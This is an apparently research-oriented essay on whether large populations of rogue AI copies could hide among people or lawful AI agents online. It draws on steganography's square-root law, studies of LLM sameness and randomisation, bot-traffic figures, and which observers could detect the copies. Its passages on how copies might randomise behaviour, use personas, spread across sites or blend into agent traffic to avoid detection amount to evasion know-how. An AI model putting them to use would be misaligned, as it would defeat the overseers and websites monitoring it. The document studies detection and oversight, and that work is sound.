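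Suppose people end 50% of their forum posts with a question, and copies end 55% of theirs with one. If 100 copies write one post each, they produce about 5 more questions than 100 people would, which is within the usual chance variation (the standard deviation is also 5). With 10,000 copies, the excess is about 500, while the standard deviation is only 50. To be as well hidden as the 100 copies, the 10,000 would have to lower their rate to 50.5%, and a million copies would have to lower theirs to 50.05%.

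The requirement is stricter for a phrase that no person uses, because the chance that n copies all avoid it is roughly exp(−nd), where d is the chance that any one copy uses it. If the population grew a hundredfold, each copy would have to use the phrase a hundredth as often to keep that chance the same.

Both calculations favour the observer by assuming that the observer knows exactly how people behave. If the share of human posts that end with a question drifts by a percentage point from week to week, the observer can't detect a deviation of half a point, however many accounts they examine. Copies in very large populations therefore don't need to match human rates as precisely as the formula implies, at least for habits whose human rate is uncertain.

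### What steganography adds

Researchers in steganography, the practice of hiding messages in innocuous objects such as photographs, have studied a similar problem. *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) presents a simple version of the field's "square root law". An image has n pixels, each black or white, and a hidden message affects about m of them. An unaffected pixel is white with probability p, and an affected one with a different probability q. As n grows, a detector can become arbitrarily accurate if m grows faster than √n, but every detector eventually does little better than guessing if m grows more slowly.

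The same mathematics describes copies in a crowd if we replace pixels with visitors and affected pixels with copies. Suppose people show some habit 50% of the time and copies show it 60% of the time. Raising the total by one standard deviation would take 500 copies on a site with 10,000 visitors and 5,000 copies on a site with a million. A crowd a hundred times larger hides only ten times as many copies, so the share of visitors who can safely be copies falls from 5% to 0.5%.

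Experiments also support the law. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008), by Ker and colleagues, tested three ways of hiding messages in digital images against four detection methods, and the results closely matched the law. But according to *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013), the law does not hold in some models of the problem, where the message can grow in direct proportion to the size of the cover.

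Ker points out that the square-root limit disappears if objects with a message have exactly the same distribution as objects without one, because nobody can then detect the message. This requires exact knowledge of the cover, which *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* describes as unrealistic for complex material such as digital media. Copies imitating people face the same difficulty. But a rogue copy doing the same work in the same harness as lawful copies of its own model already has the right distribution.

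Another exception arises when the observer is unsure what is normal. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) studies a case in which a third party's interference causes this uncertainty. Websites face the same uncertainty because their human visitors' behaviour keeps changing.

The analogy also fails in other ways, most of which make the copies easier to detect. Someone hiding a message starts with a clean photograph and can leave most of it unchanged, whereas everything a copy writes comes from the same weights. The simple version of the law also assumes that the affected pixels vary independently, but copies that share a habit tend to deviate together, so an observer can measure the correlation between them as well as the average.

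### Models are bad at being random

Copies could become less alike by making choices at random, but language models do this poorly. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models to draw numbers from 15 probability distributions. When a model produced 1,000 numbers in one response, the median pass rate was 7%. When each number came from a separate request, as it would with separate copies, 10 of the 11 models failed on every distribution.

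*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, answered 42 in 78% of 200 attempts. At that rate, two copies would agree at least 61% of the time, compared with 1% if the choice were truly random. When the instructions ruled out 42, the model chose 37 in 52% of attempts, so copies would still share a preferred number.

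On some tasks, raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, would not have been enough to produce a 70/30 split between answers. The model preferred one answer so strongly that this would have required a temperature of about 17, and the service allowed at most 2.

But the same model could describe the distribution it failed to follow. Jang and colleagues found that the total variation distance between the distribution they requested and the one they got averaged 0.52 when the model drew one answer at a time and 0.03 when it stated the probabilities. An ordinary program can generate random numbers, and *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found that sufficiently powerful models can do so fairly well with tools. According to the paper, the overhead is too high for agents that need random choices often, but it would probably not stop a determined population.

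Random numbers help copies pass as unrelated only if the copies can identify which habits to randomise and predict how people vary on each. Jang and colleagues provide some evidence on the second requirement. They also asked GPT-4o how Americans would answer 100 survey questions, and the distributions it described were at an average distance of 0.22 from the real results. If copies drew their answers from a distribution that far from the human one, then by the earlier formula an observer would need at most 191 answers to bring the combined error below 1%. The observer would also need to know the true human distribution, which pollsters know for survey questions but website operators usually don't know for habits of writing or clicking.

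### Copies rewarded for being different

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues come closest to testing directly whether copies can avoid resembling each other in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026). They asked people and 16 language models to name things such as a city or a letter of the alphabet. Some participants earned a reward for matching another participant of the same kind, some for giving a different answer, and some for any valid answer. The participants couldn't communicate.

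When rewarded for matching, copies of one model agreed 72% of the time and people 31%. When rewarded for differing, copies still agreed 27% of the time and people 3.5%. At those rates, a thousand copies would produce about 135,000 matching pairs, and a thousand people about 17,500. The models were also more alike than people when neither matching nor differing was rewarded.

The copies' written reasoning shows that many understood they should choose something obscure, but identical copies tend to think of the same obscure thing. Telling them that the other player was an identical copy made little difference on average. Higher temperatures reduced agreement, as did having the model list many valid answers and then pick one at random. But Ballestero and colleagues found that people were still better at differing than copies run at extreme temperatures, and concluded that poor randomisation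 explains only part of the gap.

This is better evidence than the studies of metaphors about time, because people did the same task. But it covers only short answers to simple questions. Copies that could communicate might also agree in advance who would say what, although an observer might be able to detect the messages they exchanged to do so.

### Personas and requests for variety

Each copy might play a different character. Survey researchers have tried something similar, using models with invented personas in place of human respondents. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas with a specified race, sex, age, education, income and political party, and put the same question to the same persona 50 times. In 57% of cases, all 50 answers were identical.

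A copy that gives much the same answer whenever a question is repeated is not suspicious, because a real person would do the same. Several copies with similar personas are harder to pass off as unrelated, because they will mostly agree with each other, while fifty real people of the same age, income and party still disagree about many things. When a model answered as 100 personas, its pooled answers were at an average distance of 0.46 from the real survey results, about twice as far as its own description of public opinion.

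*Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) found that more varied sets of personas tended to produce more varied responses. *Beyond the Hivemind* (2026), by contrast, cites research suggesting that personas make mostly superficial changes to the behaviour of models trained extensively to follow human preferences. Both could be right, since personas can make a model's answers more varied, but still less varied than people's.

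The best-known method of prompting for variety comes from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*. They attribute much of the sameness to the people whose ratings help train models. In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal ratings for correctness, the raters tended to consider the more typical answer more helpful. Suppose that training rewards typical answers with weight α, while a penalty β keeps the model close to its earlier version. Among equally good answers, the probability of answer y then changes from π(y) to

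π*(y) ∝ π(y)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which exaggerates the model's existing preferences. If γ were 5, for instance, a model that had told two equally good jokes 60% and 40% of the time would tell them 88% and 12% of the time.

Human ratings probably don't fully explain the loss of variety. Jang and colleagues found a similar loss in a model from the company Mistral that, according to public descriptions, was not trained on human ratings. In another family of models, the loss grew at every training stage after the first.

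In Verbalized Sampling, the user asks the model for several answers and their probabilities. In creative writing, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did. According to *Verbalized Sampling*, the method recovered about two-thirds of the diversity the model had before post-training, and more capable models benefited more. Quality fell when the user requested too many answers at once.

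*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), an independent comparison, found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as, or somewhat worse than, asking for all possible answers. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, its coverage score was 92.8% with the plain request and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt.

Even a doubling of diversity doesn't show that copies can pass as unrelated people, because it is a comparison with the model's default, not with variety among people. Variety within one response also doesn't ensure variety between copies. If every copy lists the same five jokes and picks one at random, any two copies will choose the same joke a fifth of the time.

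A population that controls its own weights could also retrain itself to vary its behaviour more. *PRISM* (2026) proposes extra training that makes a model's varied answers easier to bring out on demand. The method is meant to improve problem solving and has not been tested as a disguise, and the retrained copies would still share a signature.

### Traces in unrelated data

Some shared traits may leave traces in output that seems unrelated to them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect of this kind, called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers, then train a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes develops a preference for cats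 too.

According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), a student model inherits its teacher's trait only if the two have the same base model. This suggests that an instruction can slightly change even a model's choice of numbers, and that another model with the same base can respond to changes that people don't notice.

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It occurred when they trained a small add-on to the student's weights, a method called LoRA, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on context. In one test, the student's rate of naming the wolf as its favourite animal rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with the same standing instructions as in training, but only to 12.9% with none.

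The trace can be present even when the student doesn't acquire the trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) approximately recovered the teacher's instructions from the number sequences, even for models whose students hardly changed. This result is more relevant to detection than the transfer is, because rogue and lawful copies of a model have the same weights but different instructions. Traces of those instructions might therefore help to separate the copies.

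For now, this is only a possibility. Nief and colleagues used 10,000 examples per dataset, all in one simple format and from a teacher with one known instruction. Rogue copies would post in many different contexts, and an observer would first have to know which posts belonged together. None of these experiments tested whether copies could be identified among people or lawful agents. The results give reason to doubt that a population could find and remove every trace it leaves, but they don't give websites a working detector.

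### When the observer adapts

Changes in behaviour that evade a detector may stop working once the detector is retrained. Random delays weakened Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifier, but it recovered most of its accuracy after retraining by relying less on when the agents acted and more on what they did. In a separate test with three models, actions alone gave F1 scores between 0.70 and 0.74, compared with 0.33 for guessing.

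Lugoloobi and colleagues also told four models to follow the same browsing procedure, which might have hidden the differences between them. The existing classifier's F1 score fell from 0.917 to 0.443, but rose to 0.955 after retraining. The researchers conclude that the instructions mainly made the sessions unfamiliar to the classifier and did not remove the models' signatures.

Fitting a classifier for all 14 models took about three seconds, but collecting the recordings for the whole study took about three days. The main obstacle for an observer is getting recordings with reliable labels. Anyone can make them for a public model, but for a rogue population an observer would need a captured copy or some accounts already known to belong to it. The tests distinguished models from each other, so we can't tell from them whether the disguised agents would have passed as people.

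Adding randomness has a further limit, which a short calculation makes clear. Suppose that a feature has variance 1 and correlation ρ among the copies, and each copy adds independent noise with variance v. The new correlation is

ρ / (1 + v)

Reducing the correlation a hundredfold requires v = 99, which makes the copies' behaviour ten times as spread out as people's. An observer could then detect the copies by their abnormal spread instead of their correlation. To avoid this, the copies would have to replace their usual behaviour rather than just adding noise to it.

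Fullstory, a company that records how visitors use commercial websites, says it gave its customers a way to recognise Muse, an AI agent from Meta, in early October 2026. Around 16 October, the traffic it identified as Muse fell sharply. The company says that people were still using the agent but its behaviour had changed, and that it rebuilt its detection within hours using sessions it had already recorded. In a separate informal test, Muse passed several simple checks meant to tell people from agents after a Fullstory engineer asked it to avoid detection.

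This is one vendor's account, in an article that promotes its product. Fullstory gives no error rates and doesn't explain how it confirmed which sessions came from Muse. It believes the agent changed to avoid detection, but an ordinary software update could also have altered its behaviour. If the account is accurate, it supports parts of both cases, because a widely used agent changed enough within days to escape an existing detector but still behaved regularly enough for a new one to detect it. Fullstory had published its earlier methods and now intends to keep them secret, so an agent's developer may find it harder to work out what to change next time.

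### What variation costs

Variation can make copies worse at their work. *Beyond the Hivemind* notes that when sampling is random enough to break a model's usual consensus, the model starts producing ungrammatical text, which would defeat the purpose of the disguise. Delays also slow the copies down. An extra pause averaging two and a half seconds per action adds about four minutes to a session of 100 actions.

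The copies can't vary their goal as freely as their style, but they can pursue it less often and mix it with ordinary activity. This resembles what Ker calls batch steganography, in which a sender spreads one message over many images and an observer combines weak evidence from all of them. Ker reports that the amount a sender can safely hide this way also follows a square-root law under mild conditions. He describes the contest between sender and observer as a game in which neither side has a best fixed strategy, and as of 2010 researchers had solved only a few special cases.

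Suppose that 10% of posts on a local forum normally favour a certain candidate. Among 10,000 posts, the number of favourable ones has a standard deviation of 30, so copies could add about 30 without exceeding ordinary variation. Among a million posts, they could add about 300. If the copies wrote all the posts, a population a hundred times larger would gain only ten times as much extra support. Changing the wording of the posts would not raise this limit, because the observer is counting which candidate they favour.

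The limit is looser when real opinion is shifting, since the observer can't be sure that 10% is still normal. It also matters much less for goals that don't require volume. If a population needs only one copy to steal one file, all the others can behave normally, and their number would add little to the evidence against the population.

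## How much cover legitimate AI traffic gives

Copies that can't vary enough to pass as people might still pass as ordinary AI agents, if enough ordinary agents surround them. Bots were reported in June 2026 to have overtaken people online, but that figure counts every automated request for a web page, including those by search crawlers and simple scripts. Copies that sign in, buy or post have far fewer legitimate agents to blend in with, although the number is growing quickly.

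### What the 57% counts

Observer's *Matthew Prince Wants Cloudflare to Gatekeep the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that Cloudflare's chief executive posted data in June showing that bots made 57.4% of requests for web pages and people 42.6%. He had not expected bots to pass people until 2027. The measure covers only requests for HTML pages, according to Cloudflare's *Worldwide Overview*, so it excludes video streams and most of the data that phone apps exchange.

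Descriptions of the figure soon became broader. The Jerusalem Post's *AI agents, bots surpass humans in traffic online, Cloudfare says* described it as almost 60% of "all Internet traffic worldwide". Cloudflare employees Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear added to the confusion in *Content Independence Day, one year on* by calling the event a milestone for "agent traffic", although the count includes many bots that are not agents. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, Rynne Whitnah, who works on AI there, attributes much of the count to scrapers and search indexing, and thinks that bots have outnumbered people in this sense for a long time.

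A count of requests is also a poor measure of how many visitors there are. Thubron (2026), in *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet*, repeats Prince's example of a person who visits five websites to shop for a camera and an AI agent that visits 5,000 for the same task. One such agent would produce as many visits as a thousand people. Prince has forecast that automated traffic will reach a thousand times human traffic, perhaps within five years, but if all of it came from agents like this one, there would be only one agent per person.

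Other measurements differ widely. The French technology group Thales put bots at 53% of traffic in 2025, but that figure covers only what Thales observed through its own systems, according to Business News This Week's *Are AI Bots Visiting Your Website More Than Humans*. Cloudflare's figure in September 2025 was nearly a third, according to *Dead Internet Theory Is 17% of the Way to Becoming Reality*. In June 2026, Cloudflare's figure moved between about 56% and 62% within a week. By late September, Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) still put bots at more than half of traffic, and in November POTs and PANs' *Beware the Bots* (2026) gave a second-hand figure of nearly two-thirds.

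The bot share also depends heavily on where requests come from. PPC Land reports an analysis by Decodo, which sells tools for collecting web data, in which bots made 15% of requests from India, 21% from the United Kingdom and 74% from Singapore. These differences mostly reflect where data centres are located. No single percentage therefore describes the traffic that an AI copy would join on a particular site.

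### The share that agents make up

Three kinds of AI system visit websites in large numbers. Training crawlers collect pages in bulk to build new models, and scrapers fetch current information, such as prices, for AI products to use in their answers. Agents navigate pages, fill in forms and complete transactions for a user. HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, counts the three separately.

According to HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026), training crawlers made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic in 2025 and scrapers 31.9%, which leaves about 0.6% for agents. Agent traffic grew by 7,851% in a year, but the company stresses that it started from a very low base. In December, after most of that growth, agents still made up only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic.

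Newer figures from DataDome, another company that sells bot protection, support the same conclusion. Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026) reports that DataDome recorded nearly 25 billion requests by AI systems between July and September 2026, half of them from two of Meta's crawlers. Browsers operated by AI agents made 12.5 million requests in August and 58.2 million in September, but the September figure is only about 0.7% of the quarter's monthly average for all AI traffic.

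| Figure | What it is a share of | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 57.4% bots | Requests for web pages, June 2026 | Observer |
| 52% for AI training | Requests by crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare can identify, June 2026 | Weiss and colleagues |
| 67.5% training crawlers | AI-driven traffic in 2025 | HUMAN Security |
| About 0.6% agents | AI-driven traffic in 2025 | Subtraction from HUMAN's figures |
| 1.7% agents | AI-driven traffic in December 2025 | HUMAN Security |
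| About 0.7% agentic browsers | An average month of DataDome's AI traffic, compared with September 2026 | Division of the figures in Help Net Security |

Mixing these denominators produces impossible totals. PPC Land put training crawlers at 50.6% "of the total" and search crawlers at 10.7%, which together exceed the 57.4% it gave for all bots. The two crawler figures make sense only as shares of crawler traffic, which is how Cloudflare defines its breakdown by purpose. The column of shares in HUMAN Security's *The CISO's Guide to AI and Agentic Traffic* adds up to 101.1% because it combines full-year shares for crawlers and scrapers with the December share for agents.

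As a rough estimate, agents make about 1% of page requests, or one for every 44 made by people. This assumes that AI drove all of the 57.4% of page requests that Cloudflare attributes to bots, which overstates AI's share, and that agents made 1.7% of those. The two percentages come from different companies' customers at different dates, so the estimate could be wrong by a large factor.

This figure could also be too low because some agents pass as people. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) points out that detection systems count only traffic that declares itself automated or matches a known signature. In 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising some of its crawling as an ordinary browser. According to PPC Land, the undeclared crawler made 3 to 6 million requests a day, while the declared one made 20 to 25 million. But even if hidden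 agents outnumbered the counted ones nine to one, agents would still make only about a tenth of page requests.

The earlier base-rate calculation assumed that lawful AI agents made up a tenth of a site's sessions, which put the chance that any given agent was rogue at about 1%. If lawful agents made up only 1% of sessions, that chance would be about 9%.

Most of the cover also comes from a few products. *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that in September DataDome counted 27.4 million requests from ChatGPT's cloud browser and 19.5 million in nine days from Meta's agent Muse. Together they accounted for about four-fifths of all agentic browser requests. Perplexity's browser, Comet, lost 65% of its traffic between July and September, so a copy that resembles a less successful product may lose much of its cover within months.

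### Why a crawler is poor cover

A crawler doesn't need to open an account, fill a shopping basket or post in a forum. An agent that does any of these things leaves records that a crawler never creates, so heavy crawler traffic doesn't make those records harder to examine.

Imagine a forum that receives 100,000 page requests a day, 57,000 of them from bots. Its members write 2,000 posts a day, 20 of them by legitimate AI agents. If 100 rogue copies each add one post a day, an observer who can recognise AI agents will find 120 agent posts a day, 83% of them rogue. Crawlers don't affect this share, however many pages they request, because they don't post and so are not in the copies' anonymity set.

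Many crawlers are also easy to identify and exclude. Search Engine Journal's *Complete Crawler List For AI User-Agents* (2026) lists the names that AI companies' crawlers give when they request a page. For most of these crawlers, the companies also publish the internet addresses they use, so a site can check a visitor's address against the published ones. HUMAN found that many requests in the name of ChatGPT, Mistral or Perplexity did not come from those companies' systems.

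Copies that only read have much better cover. On Search Engine Journal's site, OpenAI's training crawler made 790 requests a day, while the program that fetches pages for ChatGPT's users made 11,100. A rogue copy looking up information would behave much like this fetcher, though an observer could still tell them apart by the fetcher's IP address.

The expected growth in traffic will therefore give more cover to copies that read web pages than to copies that buy things. In Prince's example, the shopping agent visits 5,000 websites, but its user wants only one camera. Lawful agents could multiply the number of pages read a thousandfold without buying more than their users would have. Copies that act need cover from legitimate activity of the same kind, such as other agents' purchases on a shopping site.

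### Logins and purchases

HUMAN also recorded which pages agents visited in 2025. Product and search pages received 77% of agent traffic, account pages 8.8%, sign-in pages 5% and checkout pages 2.3%. Agents made up about 0.6% of AI-driven traffic, so roughly one AI-driven request in 7,000 came from an agent visiting a checkout page. The distribution had hardly changed by May 2026, when checkout pages received 2.4%, according to PPC Land.

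The security company Cequence found a much larger change later in the year, Infosecurity Magazine reports. From 16 May to 15 November, it tracked AI agents visiting the businesses it protects. Among the agents present throughout, the share of visits that involved signing in, booking, buying, paying or managing an account rose from 1.4% in May to 13% in November.

That ninefold rise in share overstates the growth in cover. Visits with such actions grew by 240%, while visits that involved only reading fell by 73%. If reading had stayed constant, the share would have risen from 1.4% to only about 5%. A copy trying to hide among agents that buy things gains cover from the additional buyers, not from the drop in reading.

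The comparison also leaves out newly released agents. Six new types appeared between 25 September and 7 October, including Muse, which took action on 51% of its visits in its first 30 days. Muse accounted for 40% of all agent visits involving action in that period. A single product launch can therefore provide much of the cover, mainly for copies that resemble the new product.

DataDome's much lower figure for Muse isn't directly comparable with Cequence's, because DataDome counts requests and Cequence counts visits. In DataDome's sample, only 8.9% of Muse's requests reached sensitive pages such as logins, payments and forms. An agent that reads twenty pages and then signs in has taken action on that visit, even though only one or two of its requests reached a sensitive page. Forms received 81% of the requests to sensitive pages, about eight times as many as login pages, so fewer than 1%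 of all Muse's requests in the sample reached a login page.

Agent traffic is still small in absolute terms. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Cequence sample of 281,627 agent visits across five industries in mid-October. In 85% of them, the agent only read pages or compared products. The remaining visits, roughly 40,000, went further.

Purchases were rarer still. Cequence found that agents normally bought something on 0.2% of visits, but on 3% during the early holiday sales from 5 to 15 November. In a sample the size of October's, those rates would give about 560 purchases in normal conditions and 8,400 during the sales. A thousand copies, each buying one item, would outnumber the legitimate buyers in normal conditions but not during the sales, so cover can depend on the season.

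As lawful agents take more actions, fast navigation and automatic form-filling become less suspicious. Edwards (2026), in *Measuring the AI-Driven Internet*, a summary of HUMAN's report, writes that both used to be signs of an attack but are now normal for a shopping agent. Muse has also made data-centre addresses less suspicious. In DataDome's sample, 99.3% of Muse's requests came from cloud and content delivery systems, so a site that wants Muse's customers can't simply block visitors from data centres.

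### Public posts

None of the companies' figures shows how many public posts lawful agents write. The closest evidence comes from research on social media bots. *Los bots ya generan el 53% del tráfico de internet* (Céspedes García, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University study of nearly 5 billion tweets by 200 million users. Bots produced about 20% of the conversation about major events on average, and up to 43% around tense political moments such as elections.

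The tweets date from 2018 to 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. The bots retweeted far more than people did and replied less, so they would be good cover for copies that repeat other people's posts but poor cover for copies that hold conversations. The bots also may not have been lawful, and a platform already trying to remove such bots would have no reason to spare the copies among them.

Estimates of how many accounts are bots can be badly wrong. Suppose that 5% of a platform's accounts are bots, and that a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 15% of human accounts. It will flag 4% of all accounts correctly and 14.25% wrongly. Anyone who counts every flagged account as a bot will estimate that about 18% of accounts are bots, more than three times the true figure.

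A researcher who knows the error rates can correct for them. If s is the flagged share, h the share of bots that the detector catches and f the share of people it wrongly flags, the estimated share of bots is

(s − f) / (h − f)

With the correct rates, this gives 5%. If the researcher believes f is 14%, the estimate rises to 6.4%, and if they believe it is 16%, the estimate falls to 3.5%. When bots are rare, small errors in the rates assumed for the detector change the estimate a lot.

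In *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023), Cresci, Yang, Menczer and colleagues attribute seemingly irreconcilable findings about social bots to biases, exaggerated results and misconceptions. Yang and Menczer (2022) argued that even a precise count of inauthentic accounts would do little to solve problems such as misinformation, because those problems usually involve many human users. A precise count would not show how much cover legitimate AI traffic gives either, since an observer also needs to know what the bots do.

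Traffic figures have the same weakness, because they depend on telling bots from people. Avani Wildani, a former head of AI research at Cloudflare, called this "a constant struggle" for the industry in *Bots outnumber humans online* (Ma and Wong, 2026).

Many people now write with AI, which gives AI-written posts another source of cover that traffic figures don't capture. If a forum member asks a chatbot to draft a reply and pastes it in, the text has the model's habits even though a person posted it. An observer who looked only at wording would group this member with copies of the same model, but one who could also see typing and mouse movement might be able to separate them.

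The amount of AI writing online suggests that this cover is already substantial, at least for articles and new websites. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), the company Graphite classified 14% of the articles that ranked in Google Search as AI-generated. *Dead Internet Theory Is 17% of the Way to Becoming Reality* describes a study that found 35.3% of newly published websites were at least partly AI-generated by May 2025. Forum posts may differ from both. Researchers told Axios that nobody can yet make a definitive count of AI writing, partly because people and AI often write together.

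### Attackers under an agent's name

An attacker can claim to be a legitimate AI agent without resembling one. Pogorelec describes a case from Cequence's data in which traffic using the name of a popular consumer AI agent made 414,210 visits to an online marketplace in one week of October. Every visit went to the sign-in page and ended in an error. The attackers were trying stolen usernames and passwords in bulk.

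This supports the view that cover can be easy to get. Unless a site verifies an agent's identity, any program can use a trusted name, and a site that admitted visitors by name alone would have let all of these in. Site owners also have a reason to be lenient about visitors they are unsure of. In a survey of 300 leaders in US financial services by the detection company Fingerprint, 40% said their main fear was losing customers by mistakenly blocking legitimate AI assistants.

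But the visitors using the name didn't behave like genuine agents, which mostly read pages and compare products. They did nothing except fail to sign in. There were also far too many of them, about one and a half times as many as all the genuine agent visits that Cequence counted in five industries that week. Even if all those genuine visits had gone to this one marketplace under the same name, about 60% of the visitors using it would have been attackers.

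An AI agent's name also becomes worse cover as more impostors use it. Between May and mid-October, bots using AI agents' names to search Cequence's customers' sites for passwords, keys and similar secrets went from fewer than 30 visits a day to about 1,450. Such bots made 63% of all visits that claimed to come from Perplexity's agents. Cequence stresses that this does not implicate Perplexity, but a website owner with these figures would have good reason to distrust the name.

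The marketplace case is weak evidence about copies of an AI model, because simple scripts could have carried out the whole attack. It shows what happens when a large group repeats one unusual action, which is the easiest pattern to detect. Cequence also sells a service that judges visitors by behaviour, so it has an interest in publicising cases where identifying visitors by name fails. In another of its cases, the service blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts at a consumer brand in 31 days, and about 82% of this traffic had looked too human for conventional bot detection to stop.

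### A fleet that updated together

In Cequence's second case, a genuine AI agent's software identified itself as an ordinary desktop browser. In September, the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal AI agent, new automated traffic appeared on a major telecom carrier's websites. It grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000 within three weeks. The agents signed in, completed extra security checks, read bills and put devices in shopping baskets.

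A new version of the browser then came out. The carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt it, but its share of the new stream rose from almost nothing to around 98% in about 48 hours. This is what an observer would expect if one operator was updating a fleet of browsers it managed in the cloud.

The case illustrates pooled detection. If customers had adopted the update at a steady rate over the two weeks, about one in seven would have had it after two days, so one updated browser would not have been suspicious. But if an observer had already picked out ten sessions for some other reason, and they belonged to independent customers, the chance that all ten had updated by then would be (1/7)¹⁰, or about 1 in 280 million.

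The observer needs that other reason because a site with 10,000 customers would have more than 1,400 on the new version after two days, and anyone could choose ten of those and find that they matched. Pogorelec doesn't explain how Cequence separated the stream from other visitors before the update. If Cequence had used some other strong sign of a common source, the update only confirmed a link that the company already suspected.

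The synchronised update did not come from the model's weights either. A troll farm with one IT department could also update all its computers in two days and be exposed by the same sign, whereas volunteers using their own computers would not leave it. So the case supports the claim that copies are easier to detect than people only to the extent that copies more often run on centrally managed systems, which seems likely but depends on how people deploy them.

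The other side can point out that the monitoring system scored more than 270,000 of the fleet's transactions as automated but not malicious, and that the carrier then let the traffic continue under observation. Those transactions could provide the kind of cover a rogue copy would need, since they involved signing in and using accounts. If a rogue copy had been running inside the same service, its browser would have updated with all the others, so the carrier could not have used the sign that exposed the fleet to tell that copy from the rest.

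## Who is in a position to see the pattern

The fleet on the telecom carrier's websites was easy to notice partly because all its agents visited one company. If they had spread across a hundred companies, each company would have had only a small part of the evidence.

The correlation model shows how much this would weaken detection. Suppose 1,000 copies with ρ = 0.05 are spread over 100 websites, ten on each. The variance ratio for ten copies is only 1.45. Even if a site has already picked out its ten, the test on their total detects them about 10% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. An observer with data on all 1,000 who runs the same test detects them about 78% of the time.

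Who could have all 1,000 depends on where the copies run and what they do. The table compares five vantage points.

| Observer | Sees | Could link accounts by | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One website | Requests, clicks and typing on its own pages; its own accounts and orders | Similar behaviour, payment details, delivery addresses | The same copies on other sites; their instructions |
| Network operator serving many sites | Requests to all its customers' sites | Software traces and timing that recur across sites | Sites it doesn't serve; the copies' instructions |
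| Social platform | Posts, contacts and login records, often over years | Repeated joint reactions, shared login details | Activity on other platforms |
| Cloud provider | Who rents its computers, how many, and when they run | One customer or payment method behind many machines | Usually what the machines are doing; machines elsewhere |
| Company running the model | Instructions, outputs and the customer account behind each session | Similar instructions, shared billing details | Other companies' models; copies that run elsewhere |

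### Websites and the networks in front of them

*How Agents Show Up* (Loosemore, 2026) describes a small test from the perspective of a single website. Loosemore runs a British service for looking up bin collection days, and over three days in October he sent Muse through the same lookup as a person. Muse was not recognisable when it arrived, even by its internet address. It became recognisable once the page's own script ran and Muse began to click and type.

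The same AI agent can leave different evidence on the same site depending on how it gets in. Loosemore's *Does Meta’s Muse AI Agent try to pretend it’s human?* (2026) describes a test in which Meta's Muse agent used the ordinary web pages and did not declare itself. In a later test, Muse could choose its own route. It skipped the browser and used the site's interface for other programs, where it identified itself as soon as the site requested it. According to Search Engine Journal's *What Personal AI Agents Like Meta Muse And OpenAI Dots Mean*, when an agent buys through a connector, a direct link to the seller's systems, it leaves nothing in the shop's visitor data, and only the order records show the purchase.

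A company that filters requests for thousands of websites can compare requests across those sites. Southern (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees* that one security firm was able to rank the agents it encountered this way and found that Muse sent the most requests. Cequence's cases also came from this vantage point. An ordinary internet provider is in a weaker position because it mostly carries encrypted traffic that it can't read.

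Even the filtering companies often have to guess an agent's identity. Akamai, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, marks agents as presumed when it has inferred their identity from their traits and they haven't proved it. Brent Maynard, a security strategist at Akamai, warns that this label helps estimate how many agents of a type are visiting, but the next request with the same traits may come from something else. A rule that admits everything resembling Muse would also admit a good imitation.

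Those who have the evidence may not act on it. In the second half of 2025, Akamai's customers in retail and other commerce monitored more than 90% of their AI bot activity without taking further action, and let through about three-quarters of the rest without restriction.

### Platforms and cloud providers

A social platform can follow the same accounts for years, which helps it detect the most telling pattern in the Rome case, a set of accounts that repeatedly reacted together. It can also check whether accounts that post alike log in from the same place. Outside researchers can't, because login records are private. But if malicious swarms work on several platforms at once, as Schroeder and colleagues expect, each platform will have records of only part of their activity.

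Cloud providers know who pays for a thousand machines but usually not what the machines are doing, because customers expect their data to stay private. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the agent runs on a dedicated secure computer with its own browser, so a popular lawful product can also involve a huge number of nearly identical machines. A provider would therefore need a reason for suspicion beyond the number of machines, such as a stolen payment card or a complaint from a website.

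### The company running the model

The company running a model knows which sessions belong to its copies because they all run on its servers. It also has their instructions, which may matter even more. Suppose 200 accounts on 200 forums support the same candidate, each in a different style. Each forum has only one of the accounts and nothing to compare it with. The company could find the same instruction in all 200 sessions, however much the posts varied.

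The operator can also follow a copy from one website to another and often tell whether a customer asked for what the copy did. Meta, for example, has a monitoring agent called Sentinel that must approve anything Muse sends online, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*.

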